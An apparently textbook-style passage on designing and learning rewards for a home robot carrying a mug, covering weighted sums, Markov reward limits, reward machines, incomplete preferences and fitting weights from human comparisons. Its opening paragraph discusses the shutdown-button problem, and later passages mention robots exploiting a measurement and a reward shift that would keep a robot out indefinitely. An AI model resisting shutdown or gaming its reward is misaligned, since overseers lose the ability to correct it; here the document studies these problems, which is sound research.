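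A stop button is another case of interaction, because people want the robot to stop only when they have pressed it. If stopping always earns the same number of points, the robot can't do what they want both before and after the button is pressed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if preferences about shutting down are independent of preferences about the task, nobody can design a robot that is both useful and reliably willing to shut down. The paper's remedy begins by making the value of shutting down depend on what the person has asked for.

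The number of combined features grows quickly. Ten features form 45 pairs, or 1,023 combinations if we count every size, including single features. Each combination included in the sum needs a weight and evidence to estimate it. It takes less work to pick the pairs that seem likely to interact and ask people to rank the four corner cases, as in the table. Engineers can also learn weights that change with the situation.

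### Preferences between gambles

Since the robot can't guarantee what will happen, its reward has to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, and this requires a stronger kind of independence. For example, a steady but unpredictable robot might take route A (20 seconds at 0.4 m) on half its trips and route B (26 seconds at 1.0 m) on the other half. An erratic one might make a perfect pass (20 seconds at 1.0 m) on half its trips and a poor one (26 seconds at 0.4 m) on the other half. Both robots are fast on half their trips and pass at the wider distance on half their trips.

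A weighted sum must rate the steady robot and the erratic one equally, because its average score depends only on the average of each feature. With a penalty of 10 per metre, the steady robot scores −26 on every trip, while the erratic one scores −20 or −32, which also averages −26. Additive independence, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), requires the person to be indifferent between the two robots as well. The person's preference may depend only on the chances for each feature separately, not on how good and bad levels of different features combine.

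Many people would presumably choose the steady robot to avoid a pass that is both slow and close. A weighted sum could still fit their ranking of the individual passes perfectly. A designer who asks only about guaranteed outcomes won't discover the problem, so at least one question should offer a gamble.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the robot has only three ways to cross the room, and the designer gives each up to 10 points for speed and up to 10 for clearance. A fast, close pass scores (10, 0), a slow, wide pass scores (0, 10), and a moderate pass scores (4, 4). A person who wants some of each picks the moderate pass.

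With a weight of a for speed and b for room, the dash scores 10a, the crawl 10b, and the moderate pass 4a + 4b. The dash and the crawl average 5a + 5b, so at least one scores that much or more. The moderate pass therefore never wins unless a weight is negative, which would mean the person wants less speed or less room. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and weighted sums can't select options below such a line, as Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. If the moderate pass had scored (6, 6), it would have won with equal weights.

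A person who wants some room and some speed on every trip can reject a robot that alternates between dashing and crawling, even though its average of (5, 5) beats (4, 4) on both counts. Each trip with that robot gives them either no room or no speed.

Even a rule designed to protect the weaker feature can miss this preference. Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss a max-min rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. It ranks policies by the lower of their average feature scores, which is 5 for alternating and 4 for the moderate pass, so alternating ranks higher. To match this person's preference, the designer has to take the lower score on each trip and then average over trips, which gives alternating 0 and the moderate pass 4.

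There are at least two ways to put this into a weighted reward.

| Pass | Speed + room | Square roots of both, added | Speed + room + the lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close dash | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Wide crawl | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |

Taking the square root of each feature makes the first few points count more than later ones. The reward is still a sum of one score for speed and one for room, so the only problem was how the designer had measured them. Adding the lower of the two scores as a third feature suits someone who insists on having both speed and room. In either version, alternating between the extremes scores no higher on average than the extremes themselves, so the moderate pass scores highest.

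### Preferences that depend on what happened earlier

The features so far describe a whole trajectory. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward at every step, and they usually assume a Markov reward, which depends only on what is happening at that step. If a person cares how one step relates to an earlier one, there may be no Markov reward that expresses that preference.

Suppose the robot passes someone on its way out and again on its way back, and returns to the middle of the hall in between. The person doesn't mind which side it takes but wants it to take the same side both times, so they know where to expect it. A Markov reward has one number for left on the way out, one for right on the way out, and two more for the way back. Together, the two good trips, left–left and right–right, use each of these four numbers once, and so do the two bad trips. The good pair and the bad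 pair therefore have the same total, so the good trips can't both outscore the bad ones. The algebra is the same as for "fast and near", except that the interacting features belong to different moments.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward function can express some tasks, whether the designer describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any of four directions as long as it always moves in the same one.

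They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming to search for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above all others. The method requires a finite list of states and full knowledge of what each action does, so it suits a small simulation better than a home.

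Abel and colleagues tried the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Household preferences aren't random, so we can't tell from these results how often a designer will run into the problem. Another of their results has a clearer practical consequence, which is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several homes but no single reward that works in all of them.

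How much this matters depends on what the designer needs from the reward. Skalse and Abate show that any policy that fixes one action for each state can be the best policy under some Markov reward. If the designer decides that the robot will always keep left, rewarding it for keeping left is enough. The difficulty arises when the designer wants left–left and right–right to be equally good. Skalse and Abate still prefer the stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because robots in complex environments seldom find the best policy and must use the reward to choose among imperfect ones.

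Their main theorem applies when designers start with several rewards, such as one for speed and one for room, and rank policies by the average total on each. A single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in trivial cases, this excludes max-min, strict priorities, limits on one total, and rules based on how many targets a policy meets. It also excludes much of what people mean by caution, such as when someone may prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5.

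Skalse and Abate identify another kind of preference, which they call modal, that concerns what the robot could have done. One example is the instruction that it should always be able to return to its starting point. "Always be able to stop before you reach me" is similar. A robot can violate this second instruction even on a trip where nobody steps in the way and nothing goes wrong.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a preference has a Markov reward, if future rewards may count for less than present ones. The preference has to be complete and transitive and meet three more conditions.

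- Independence, which here concerns gambles rather than features. Someone who prefers B to A must also prefer "B if a coin lands heads, otherwise C" to "A if it lands heads, otherwise C".
- Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference. In its simplest form, it says that if two futures are equally likely, the person doesn't care which of them an extra event comes before.

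Someone who can tolerate one close pass a day, but not two, violates temporal indifference. Suppose the robot is equally likely to pass close or wide at lunchtime, and an extra close pass in the morning will come before one of these two outcomes. The person would much prefer it to come before the wide pass.

A limit on the average number of collisions violates independence instead. Under the earlier limit of 0.0005 per trip, the designer ranks the risk-free long route above the short cut with a collision chance of 0.001. If each option is mixed half and half with the long route, the first mixture is still just the long route. The second has an average risk of 0.0005, which meets the limit, and it saves time. The designer therefore has to rank the second mixture higher, so mixing both options with the same alternative has reversed their order.

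### Adding memory, and what it costs

If temporal indifference is the only condition that fails, rewards can still express the preference when the robot remembers its history. Bowling and colleagues point out that a preference that meets the other four conditions gives every history a utility. At each step the robot can then receive the change in utility from that step, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole trip.

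The closest-approach feature shows how this works. Here is route A at five moments:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance in metres | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | |
| Metres short of 1 m | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Increase in the worst shortfall so far | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Adding up the shortfalls gives 1.6, and this total grows if the robot lingers. Adding up only the increases in the worst shortfall so far gives 0.6, which is the shortfall at the closest moment. For this second sum, the robot has to remember only the worst shortfall so far.

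Engineers can handle events such as "passed on the left" with a reward machine, a small diagram of memory states with a reward on each move between them. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that the reward becomes Markov again once the robot tracks its memory state along with the state of its surroundings. A machine for the same-side preference records "no pass yet", "passed on the left" or "passed on the right", and deducts points if the second pass is on the other side. A machine in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for platinum, so it has to record which metal the agent picked up. The main advantage of reward machines is that standard learning algorithms still work with them.

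Memory states multiply the number of situations the robot has to learn about. Three memory states are manageable, but a separate three-way record for each of ten people makes 59,049 combinations. Remembering everything is usually impractical, because even two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce more than a million sequences.

The robot must also detect the events it is supposed to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that an ordinary reward machine depends on a labelling function, which reports when an event has happened. Without the right labels, the machine can't represent even some tasks that need no memory. The paper proposes a version that works without one. If a home robot uses an ordinary reward machine and its sensors mistake a left pass for a right one, it will keep to the wrong side afterwards.

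Some roboticists replace rewards with temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "eventually deliver the mug and never change sides". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies a policy ordering that temporal logic and reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't. But when there is no randomness, a logical formula only sorts policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't express that one change of sides is bad and three are worse.

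Even with memory, a single reward can't express preferences that violate independence, such as a limit on average collisions. The designer can instead keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of separate Markov rewards can pick out that set. The designer then has to specify how the robot should use the rewards together, which a single total would have settled.

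### Values that people can't rank

The repairs so far assume that the person could rank any two options if asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption. It gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap.

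Philosophers tell a gap from a tie by making a small improvement to one option. Suppose a person can't decide between a robot that films the hallway and one that has no camera but spills more coffee. If the two were equally good, making the filming robot a second faster would lead the person to prefer it. If the person still can't decide, the options weren't tied. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, argues that options can be "on a par", meaning that people can compare them even though neither is better and they aren't equal. A weighted reward can't represent this, because it scores each option as higher than, lower than or equal to another, and the slightest improvement breaks a tie.

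Some gaps in a person's preferences would surely close if the person reflected, or lived with each robot for a week. The small-improvement test can't rule this out for a given gap, because someone who is merely unsure may also stay undecided after a small improvement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences. The designer of a home robot may never learn whether a particular user has incomplete preferences or is only unsure, but the same repair works in both cases.

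The repair is to keep a range of weights instead of one. Suppose the person's answers place the closeness penalty somewhere between 8 and 12 per metre. Route A then scores between −24.8 and −27.2, while B scores −26, so the robot leaves them unranked. It ranks A above C, which scores −40, because A scores higher at every weight in the range. If B becomes a second faster, it scores −25, and A and B remain unranked, as they should if the person has a gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list related methods, including rewards with several separate components and utilities that are intervals rather than single numbers.

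Benavoli and colleagues add a reason to let people say "I can't choose". Someone who must pick between options they can't compare may pick differently each time, and a robot that assumes complete preferences will interpret this as irrationality. In their model, a robot with a fixed estimate of what a less than fully rational person wants has no reliable reason to defer to them. They propose that the robot represent both its own uncertainty and the person's inability to compare. Their result is mathematical and concerns a simplified game between one person and one robot. Nobody yet knows how often real users would say "I can't choose" out of laziness.

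Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to treating values as features. Whether an action is helpful depends on what the other person is trying to do, so a robot can't measure helpfulness with a sensor the way it measures clearance. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each value separately, combine the evaluations as far as they can, and then decide. A designer who follows this would keep separate scores for privacy and spilling, and record how the person traded them off, if they did.

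Their criticism is milder for narrow tasks, where they accept learning a reward if people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Most people will happily trade seconds for centimetres of clearance, but they may be less willing to trade a grandmother's privacy for fewer spills. The same robot can involve both trade-offs.

### Does having to act show that weights exist?

An obvious objection is that the robot has to choose a route before philosophers agree, and that in choosing, it treats one consideration as more important than another, so there must have been weights all along.

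In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem, because a system must still select one policy when it acts. It can do so by an implicit weighting, by an arbitrary choice, or by asking a person. But two of these methods use no weights, so the need to act can't show that weights exist, though Spizzirri doesn't draw this conclusion.

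A single choice does not reveal a person's weights, because many different weights fit it and a random choice could have produced it too. People can also make choices that no non-negative weights on speed and room explain, as the person who picked the moderate pass did.

Repeated choices are better evidence. If someone chooses consistently over many trips and responds to small improvements as a set of weights predicts, those weights describe the choices well. If the person flips between two options and small improvements make no difference, a designer can still fit weights that make the options roughly equal, but those weights will wrongly predict that a slightly better version of either option will win. The designer can test that prediction with two more questions.

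Weights that fit the robot's behaviour perfectly may still not represent the user's preferences. When the user hasn't ranked two routes, a designer who tells the robot to choose at random or to take the faster one has made a policy decision that the user did not make. Somebody should record that decision as the designer's.

Arbitrary choice can also leave the household worse off. Suppose it can't rank a filming robot against one without a camera, or the one without a camera against a slower filming robot. If it accepts any swap between unranked options, it can trade the filming robot for the one without a camera, then trade that for the slower filming robot, which is worse than the robot it started with. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but then it has to remember those options.

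The most natural option for a home robot is to ask a person. Spizzirri objects that asking about each decision doesn't scale, which is a serious problem for a system that makes millions of them. But the mug robot might need to ask only once about filming the hallway, then apply the answer until the household changes its mind.

### Questions to ask before fitting weights

The earlier checks for stable answers apply to these questions too, because a single mistaken answer can make it look as if a weighted sum cannot express the preference. All the questions concern choices within the limits on collisions and force.

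| Question | Sign that a plain weighted sum fails | Repair | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person rank any two routes? | They can't decide, and a small improvement doesn't help | Keep a range of weights and ask when the range gives no answer | More interruptions |
| Do three choices ever form a circle? | P over Q, Q over R, R over P | Show all three together, and ignore differences too small to notice | Some pairs stay unranked |
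| Does changing one feature reverse the ranking on another? | Fast is better when far and worse when near | Add a feature for the combination | One more weight for each combination |
| Does a third feature change a trade-off? | The person waits for more room only when the robot is loud | Add a combined feature, or let the weights depend on the situation | Questions about each situation |
| Does the person choose a middle option that loses at every weight? | They pick (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10) | Put each score on a curve, or add the lower score as a feature | Evidence about the shape of the curve |
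| Does it matter whether good or bad levels occur together? | They prefer the steady robot to the erratic one | Score each trip as a whole before averaging | A total that no longer splits into features |
| Does an earlier event change what the person wants next? | A second close pass is worse than the first | Add the event to the robot's memory | More states to learn, and a sensor that recognises the event |
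| Does the preference concern an average over many trips? | There is a limit on collisions per year | Keep it as a separate constraint | A method that handles constraints |
| Does it concern what the robot could have done? | "Always be able to stop before you reach me" | Measure the ability directly, for example as spare stopping distance | A reliable model of the robot's braking |

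## Fitting the weights to what people do and say

Once the designer of the mug robot has a list of features and reason to think that a weighted sum of them can match what people want, they still need to set the weights. For example, they have to decide whether a metre of room is worth 5 seconds of waiting or 20. The evidence can come from the designer's own judgement, or from people showing the robot what to do, pushing its arm when it goes wrong, or choosing between two trips.

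### Setting the weights by hand

The most direct method is to pick some weights, watch the robot, and change them until it behaves well. This gets harder with every new room. A closeness penalty that works in the hallway may send the robot on a long detour around the sofa, and lowering it for the living room may let the robot get too close in the hallway.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people tune a separate set of weights for each environment, then calculated which single reward could explain all of them. They assumed that the designer is roughly competent, meaning that a set of weights is a likely choice for an environment if the resulting path scores well on the reward the designer really has in mind.

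Suppose the designer settles on a penalty of 12 per metre in the hallway and 8 in the living room. Any penalty above 10 produces route B in the hallway, and perhaps any penalty below 18 produces the same good path around the sofa as 8 does. Any penalty between 10 and 18 would then work in both rooms, so the designer's two choices need not conflict.

Ratner and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world, where 30 people set the weights with sliders for five maps, and in a planning task for a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. Averaged over both, tuning a reward for each setting separately took 51.4% less time than tuning one reward for all of them. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best available path, was also 69.8% lower in new settings. The advantage was greatest when each setting contained only some of the features.

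In the grid-world experiment, people saw the path that the correct weights would produce, then looked for weights to reproduce it. This tested how well people turn a known goal into numbers, but not whether they know how much a metre of room is worth to them.

### Demonstrations and corrections

People who can't give a number may be able to show the robot what they want. They can give a demonstration by guiding its arm through the whole task, or a correction by pushing the arm during part of the task. Mehta and Losey argue that the two complement each other because demonstrations outline the whole task and corrections refine particular movements.

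If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the robot can combine a person's demonstrations, corrections and comparisons with Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each possible set of weights, multiplies it by how likely the person's responses would be if those weights were right, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A common assumption is that the probability of demonstrating a trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so people usually demonstrate good trajectories but sometimes make mistakes.

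Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the weights are known, which can be badly wrong. For example, someone who thinks the mug is empty may demonstrate a close pass, push the robot closer and then choose a close pass over a wide one. The robot would treat these as three independent pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same mistaken belief.

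A more basic doubt about demonstrations is whether people want a machine to behave as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this for driving in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* People drove in a simulator and later tried simulated autonomous cars with several driving styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, although their actual driving was more aggressive.

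A robot that copied these drivers would therefore learn the wrong weights, even though their demonstrations were sincere. The same gap seems likely when people meet a robot in a hallway, although that differs from riding in a car. Someone who squeezes past their partner with a full mug may not want a robot to pass them that closely. Demonstrations are probably more reliable evidence about how to hold the mug than about how close to pass.

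A correction is more specific, because the person has seen what the robot was doing and made an effort to change it. The robot can infer that the corrected movement is better than the one it had planned. It can infer much less if nobody pushes the arm, since the person may be content or may not want to grab a moving arm that is holding hot coffee. Corrections therefore work better when an owner is teaching the robot with a mug of cold water than when a visitor meets it by surprise.

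Comparisons are easier for people, who only have to watch two trips and pick one. But each answer is a single choice, so the robot has to infer the weights from very little information.

### What one comparison teaches the robot

Suppose the designer considers two kinds of person: a hurried one, with a closeness penalty of 5 per metre, and a wary one, with a penalty of 20. By the earlier scores, route A beats route B by 3 points for the hurried person and loses by 6 points for the wary one. The robot starts by giving the two kinds equal probability, and the person then picks B.

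If people never made mistakes, this answer would rule out "hurried" completely. Most roboticists instead assume the logistic choice rule, under which people usually pick the option with the higher reward and make more mistakes when the rewards are close:

probability of picking B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of A − reward of B))

This is 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%, for the hurried person and 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 99.8%, for the wary person. Since the robot started with even odds, the new probability of "wary" is 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.047), or about 95%.

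The size of this update depends on how noisy the designer thinks people's answers are. Multiplying both reward differences by 0.2 before applying the rule makes mistakes more common.

| | Original differences | Differences multiplied by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead for a hurried person | 3 | 0.6 |
| A's lead for a wary person | −6 | −1.2 |
| Chance that a hurried person picks B | 4.7% | 35% |
| Chance that a wary person picks B | 99.8% | 77% |
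| Probability of "wary" after one B | 95% | 68% |

With the noisier assumption, the robot needs four independent choices of B in a row to become as confident as one choice makes it in the first column. Assuming too little noise is risky. If a wary person picked A by accident, a robot using the first column's assumption would become 99.7% sure that they were hurried.

The noise factor also makes the size of the weights matter when predicting choices, although only their ratio affects a ranking. Doubling every weight doubles the difference between two routes' scores, so the rule predicts fewer mistakes. A designer who fits weights to choices is therefore estimating both how people trade off seconds against metres and how predictably they answer.

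The designer can use the repeated questions from the earlier checks to estimate the noise instead of guessing it. If a person who seems wary picks B about three times in four, the second column is more accurate. One noise factor may still not fit everybody, or even the same person at different times of day.

### Shi and Knox's procedure

The update above started with the features already given and used whichever two routes were available. Shi and Knox's procedure begins earlier, with a description of the task in ordinary language, and ends with questions designed to narrow down the weights as fast as possible.

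The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, while avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. For the mug robot, not taking the corner fast might matter because it avoids spilling and startling anyone. The designer keeps asking why until only objectives that matter for their own sake remain.

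Each objective then needs at least one measurable outcome, such as the length of the trip in seconds. Shi and Knox warn that a robot may learn to exploit a measurement without serving the objective behind it. This could happen with their own suggestion of measuring collision avoidance by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), because a robot could roll gently into someone's leg with very little of either.

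The list of outcomes is usually too long, so the designer next selects a few as terms in the reward. To do this, the designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others. The designer can leave out an outcome if the chosen terms already cover all its direct causes. Given the cost of measuring each outcome, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the sufficient set with the lowest total cost.

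If acceleration and the level of coffee in the mug determine how much spills, for example, the robot could measure those two instead of the spill. This saves a sensor, but it doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum will work. Acceleration spills nothing from an empty mug, so its effect depends on the coffee level. The designer would need to include the product of acceleration and coffee level as a feature, or measure the spill itself.

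In the last step, each answer cuts the region of possible weights in two and removes the side inconsistent with it. To make the cuts efficient, the person compares hypothetical outcomes, such as "10 seconds longer with half a metre more room", which the robot does not have to produce. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only slowly with the precision required.

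When only time and clearance matter, each answer can halve the range of possible penalties. Suppose the penalty lies between 0 and 40 per metre. The first question is whether half a metre of extra room is worth 10 seconds, which tests a penalty of 20. If the person says yes, the next question tests 30. After five answers, the remaining range is 1.25 wide.

But the procedure assumes that every answer is consistent with one set of weights. Suppose the true penalty is 12, but the person misreads the first question and says yes. That answer rules out every penalty below 20, including the true one. The person then correctly says no to 30, 25, 22.5 and 21.25, and the procedure ends with a penalty between 20 and 21.25. The answers don't contradict each other, so the procedure can't detect the mistake.

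The only sign of the mistake is that all the later answers move the estimate towards the edge created by the first. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the procedure never has to repeat a question, but repeating the first question would reveal this mistake. A robot using the logistic rule would keep a small probability for penalties below 20, so it could recover.

Their paper reports no experiment with people. The first two steps are still useful because they make the designer explain why each feature is in the reward. For the last step, a cautious designer could reuse the well-chosen questions and process the answers with a rule that allows for mistakes in them.

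### Two models of what people judge in a clip

In *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*, Knox (2025) describes the rule that links a person's desires to their answers as effectively a psychological model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a family of methods that includes learning a reward from comparisons. The logistic rule describes how reliably people pick the better option, but a designer also has to decide what makes an option better to them.

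This matters most when people watch short clips instead of whole trips. The usual model assumes that they judge the reward collected during the clip:

collected reward = r1 + r2 + ... + rn

Each r is the reward for one step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available behaviour, which is the clip's regret. If the robot's actions have predictable results, the formula is:

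regret = V(start) − (r1 + r2 + ... + rn + V(end))

V is the highest total reward the robot could still collect from that point until the end of the task. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of zero, however bad the situation was when it began. Both models use the logistic rule, but one compares the clips' collected rewards and the other compares their regrets, where lower is better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher collected reward because only the second includes any damage. Most viewers would presumably still prefer the second.

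The mug robot can produce the same conflict. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per second and the closeness penalty is 10 points per metre. In clip 1, the robot is 10 seconds from its destination and drives the wrong way for 3 seconds. In clip 2, it starts in a narrow passage beside someone, 8 seconds from its destination, and has to pass them at 0.4 m, which it does within 3 seconds.

| | Clip 1: wrong way | Clip 2: tight passage |
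|---|---|---|
| Best total available at the start | −10 | −14 |
| Reward collected in the clip | −3 | −9 |
| Best total available at the end | −13 | −5 |
| Regret | −10 − (−16) = 6 | −14 − (−14) = 0 |

The collected-reward model predicts that people will pick clip 1 about 99.8% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they will pick clip 2 at that same rate. A designer who assumes the wrong model could see someone sensibly choose clip 2 and conclude that the person enjoys close passes.

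When results are uncertain, the full version of regret is calculated from each action's expected result, so luck doesn't affect it. A robot that races down the hall with a full mug and happens not to spill may collect a high reward, but it still has high regret if racing was a bad decision.

Knox and colleagues compared the models using a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. The experimenters taught players these values as amounts of money and then showed them pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

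They scored each model by its average prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the answers people gave. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, while the collected-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The geometric average of the probabilities given to people's answers was therefore about 50% for random guessing, 54% for the collected-reward model and 57% for the regret model. The regret model was better, but neither model was very accurate. Part of the remaining loss came from answers of "same", which no model of this kind can predict well.

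The regret model also produced better rewards when data were scarce. Both models led to nearly perfect driving when fitted to all the answers or a large share of them. When Knox and colleagues split the answers into sets of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often.

The collected-reward model has another weakness when all the clips are the same length. Adding 2 points to every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But it could turn a penalty of 1 point per step into a gain of 1 point, and a mug robot with that reward would collect the most by staying out with the coffee forever.

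Regret is harder to calculate because the robot has to work out the best available behaviour for each set of weights it considers. The model also assumes that viewers can recognise good behaviour, but they may not be able to if they don't know that the passage is the only way through.

The mug robot's designer can avoid choosing between the two models by showing people complete deliveries. If both trips start in the same place, have predictable results and continue until the task is over, the highest total reward available at the start is the same for both and no reward remains to be collected at the end, so the two models make identical predictions. Routes A and B, which take 20 and 26 seconds, meet these conditions.

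### Asking people to answer as the model assumes

If people don't answer the way an algorithm assumes, the designer can change the algorithm or try to change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the answers, using the same kind of delivery game.

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's collected reward, another saw each clip's regret, and a third saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. Showing people either number moved their answers significantly towards the corresponding model. This isn't practical for a real robot, since anyone who could calculate the number would already know the reward.

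In a second experiment, groups of 10 people learned to calculate either collected reward or regret, and their answers moved towards the model they had learned. Other people received the training and then judged clips from a new game about a spaceship. Only the training in collected reward significantly affected their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

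Changing the question takes almost no effort, so it's the most tempting option. One group of nine people was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and a third "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording moved answers towards the collected-reward model by a small but statistically significant amount. The second had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage a third model moved people significantly towards the regret model instead.

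Training people to judge collected reward made their answers conform more closely to the model's predictions, but the rewards learned from those answers performed relatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because the model does not distinguish between some rewards that lead to different behaviour.

They describe the aim as changing how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. That makes sense in a game whose values the experimenters have just taught, but at home nobody has taught people what each outcome is worth, and they may form their preferences while answering. If asked which trip reflects better decision-making, someone who simply wants more room could give an opinion about good robot driving instead. The designer of the mug robot should probably ask which trip people would rather have in their hallway, and keep the wording the same throughout.

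### When context changes a feature's importance

A person may be wary when the mug is full and hurried when it is empty. A single closeness penalty fitted to both cases would be an average that suits neither. Fitting a separate reward to each case would waste evidence, because much of what the robot has learned about time and noise in one case still applies in the other.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) separate a person's general priorities from the effect of the situation on each feature. Their robot learns an adjusted version of a feature, called a calibrated feature, and multiplies it by the ordinary weight. For example, if the closeness penalty is 20 per metre and an empty mug reduces the closeness feature to a fifth of its usual value, the effective penalty is 4 per metre.

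| | Score for A | Score for B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mug | −20 − 12 = −32 | −26 | B |
| Empty mug | −20 − 2.4 = −22.4 | −26 | A |

The weights are the same in both rows. Mathematically, this is another way to include an interaction between features, but the robot learns the form of the interaction from people instead of using a formula the designer wrote.

To learn it, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as the distance from a laptop. The person can also answer that the two are equal. For example, the person may find an empty mug near the laptop as acceptable as one far away. From that answer, the robot learns that distance hardly matters when there is nothing to spill.

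Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users and a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. After 100 questions about the effect of context on one feature, the robot learned new sets of priorities from ordinary comparisons. With only 5 to 10 of these comparisons, its rewards were up to 15% more accurate than those of the best competing method, which also started with 100 questions. The advantage shrank when context affected all three features and both methods started with 300 questions. The "5 to 10 queries" are therefore the comparisons needed for each new set of priorities, and don't include the initial questions.

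They then asked 12 people to teach a robot how a utensil's distance from a person should depend on the utensil's sharpness, and how its distance from a stove should depend on the stove's heat. Each participant answered 100 questions per feature, after 50 for practice, in a session of 70 to 90 minutes. Participants rated the adjusted features as a better match for their preferences than the original ones, even when the robot had used only their first 25 answers. Ratings rose again with 50 answers and then levelled off.

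Participants judged the learned features on a screen, so the study doesn't show that they would have liked the resulting robot. Their views also varied considerably. Six of the 12 shared the same general view about sharp utensils and people, while the other six had five different variations on it. A robot that shipped with the most popular setting would have had the right initial setting for only half of them.

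The method also struggled to learn when a feature doesn't matter. In the simulations, the robot sometimes still treated distance as relevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty, because random questions had not covered those cases well enough. For the mug robot, the designer could deliberately include several questions with an empty mug.

### When a neural network is worth the extra data

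A neural network can learn a reward without a list of features, or learn the features themselves. Mehta and Losey take the first approach. To turn each demonstration into many comparisons, their robot generates slightly altered copies of the person's movement and trains the network to score the original above the copies. This works if the person's movement was better than the nearby alternatives, which is doubtful if their hand wobbled throughout.

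Katz and colleagues kept their four driving features and let a network learn a fifth. Each driver answered 100 questions. The researchers used 70 of the answers to train the networks and the other 30 to select the best five of 40 attempts. A second learned feature brought no significant improvement.

A hundred comparisons is a lot to ask of someone at home. Watching routes A and B takes 46 seconds, so a hundred such pairs would take about 77 minutes, even without pauses to think. Five pairs would take less than four minutes.

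The 2025 results from Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest using networks sparingly when people have given few answers. Their method used a small network for each named feature and took a weighted sum of the outputs. It did better than a method that used a network to learn a general description of the situation from people's overall choices, even when that method could combine the parts of the description in more flexible ways.

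However, the simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of context-adjusted features, so the test favored the winning method. The 12 human participants did not compare the two methods. The result is good evidence that networks need more data than necessary when a designer already knows the right features, but it is weak evidence about preferences that nobody knows how to describe.

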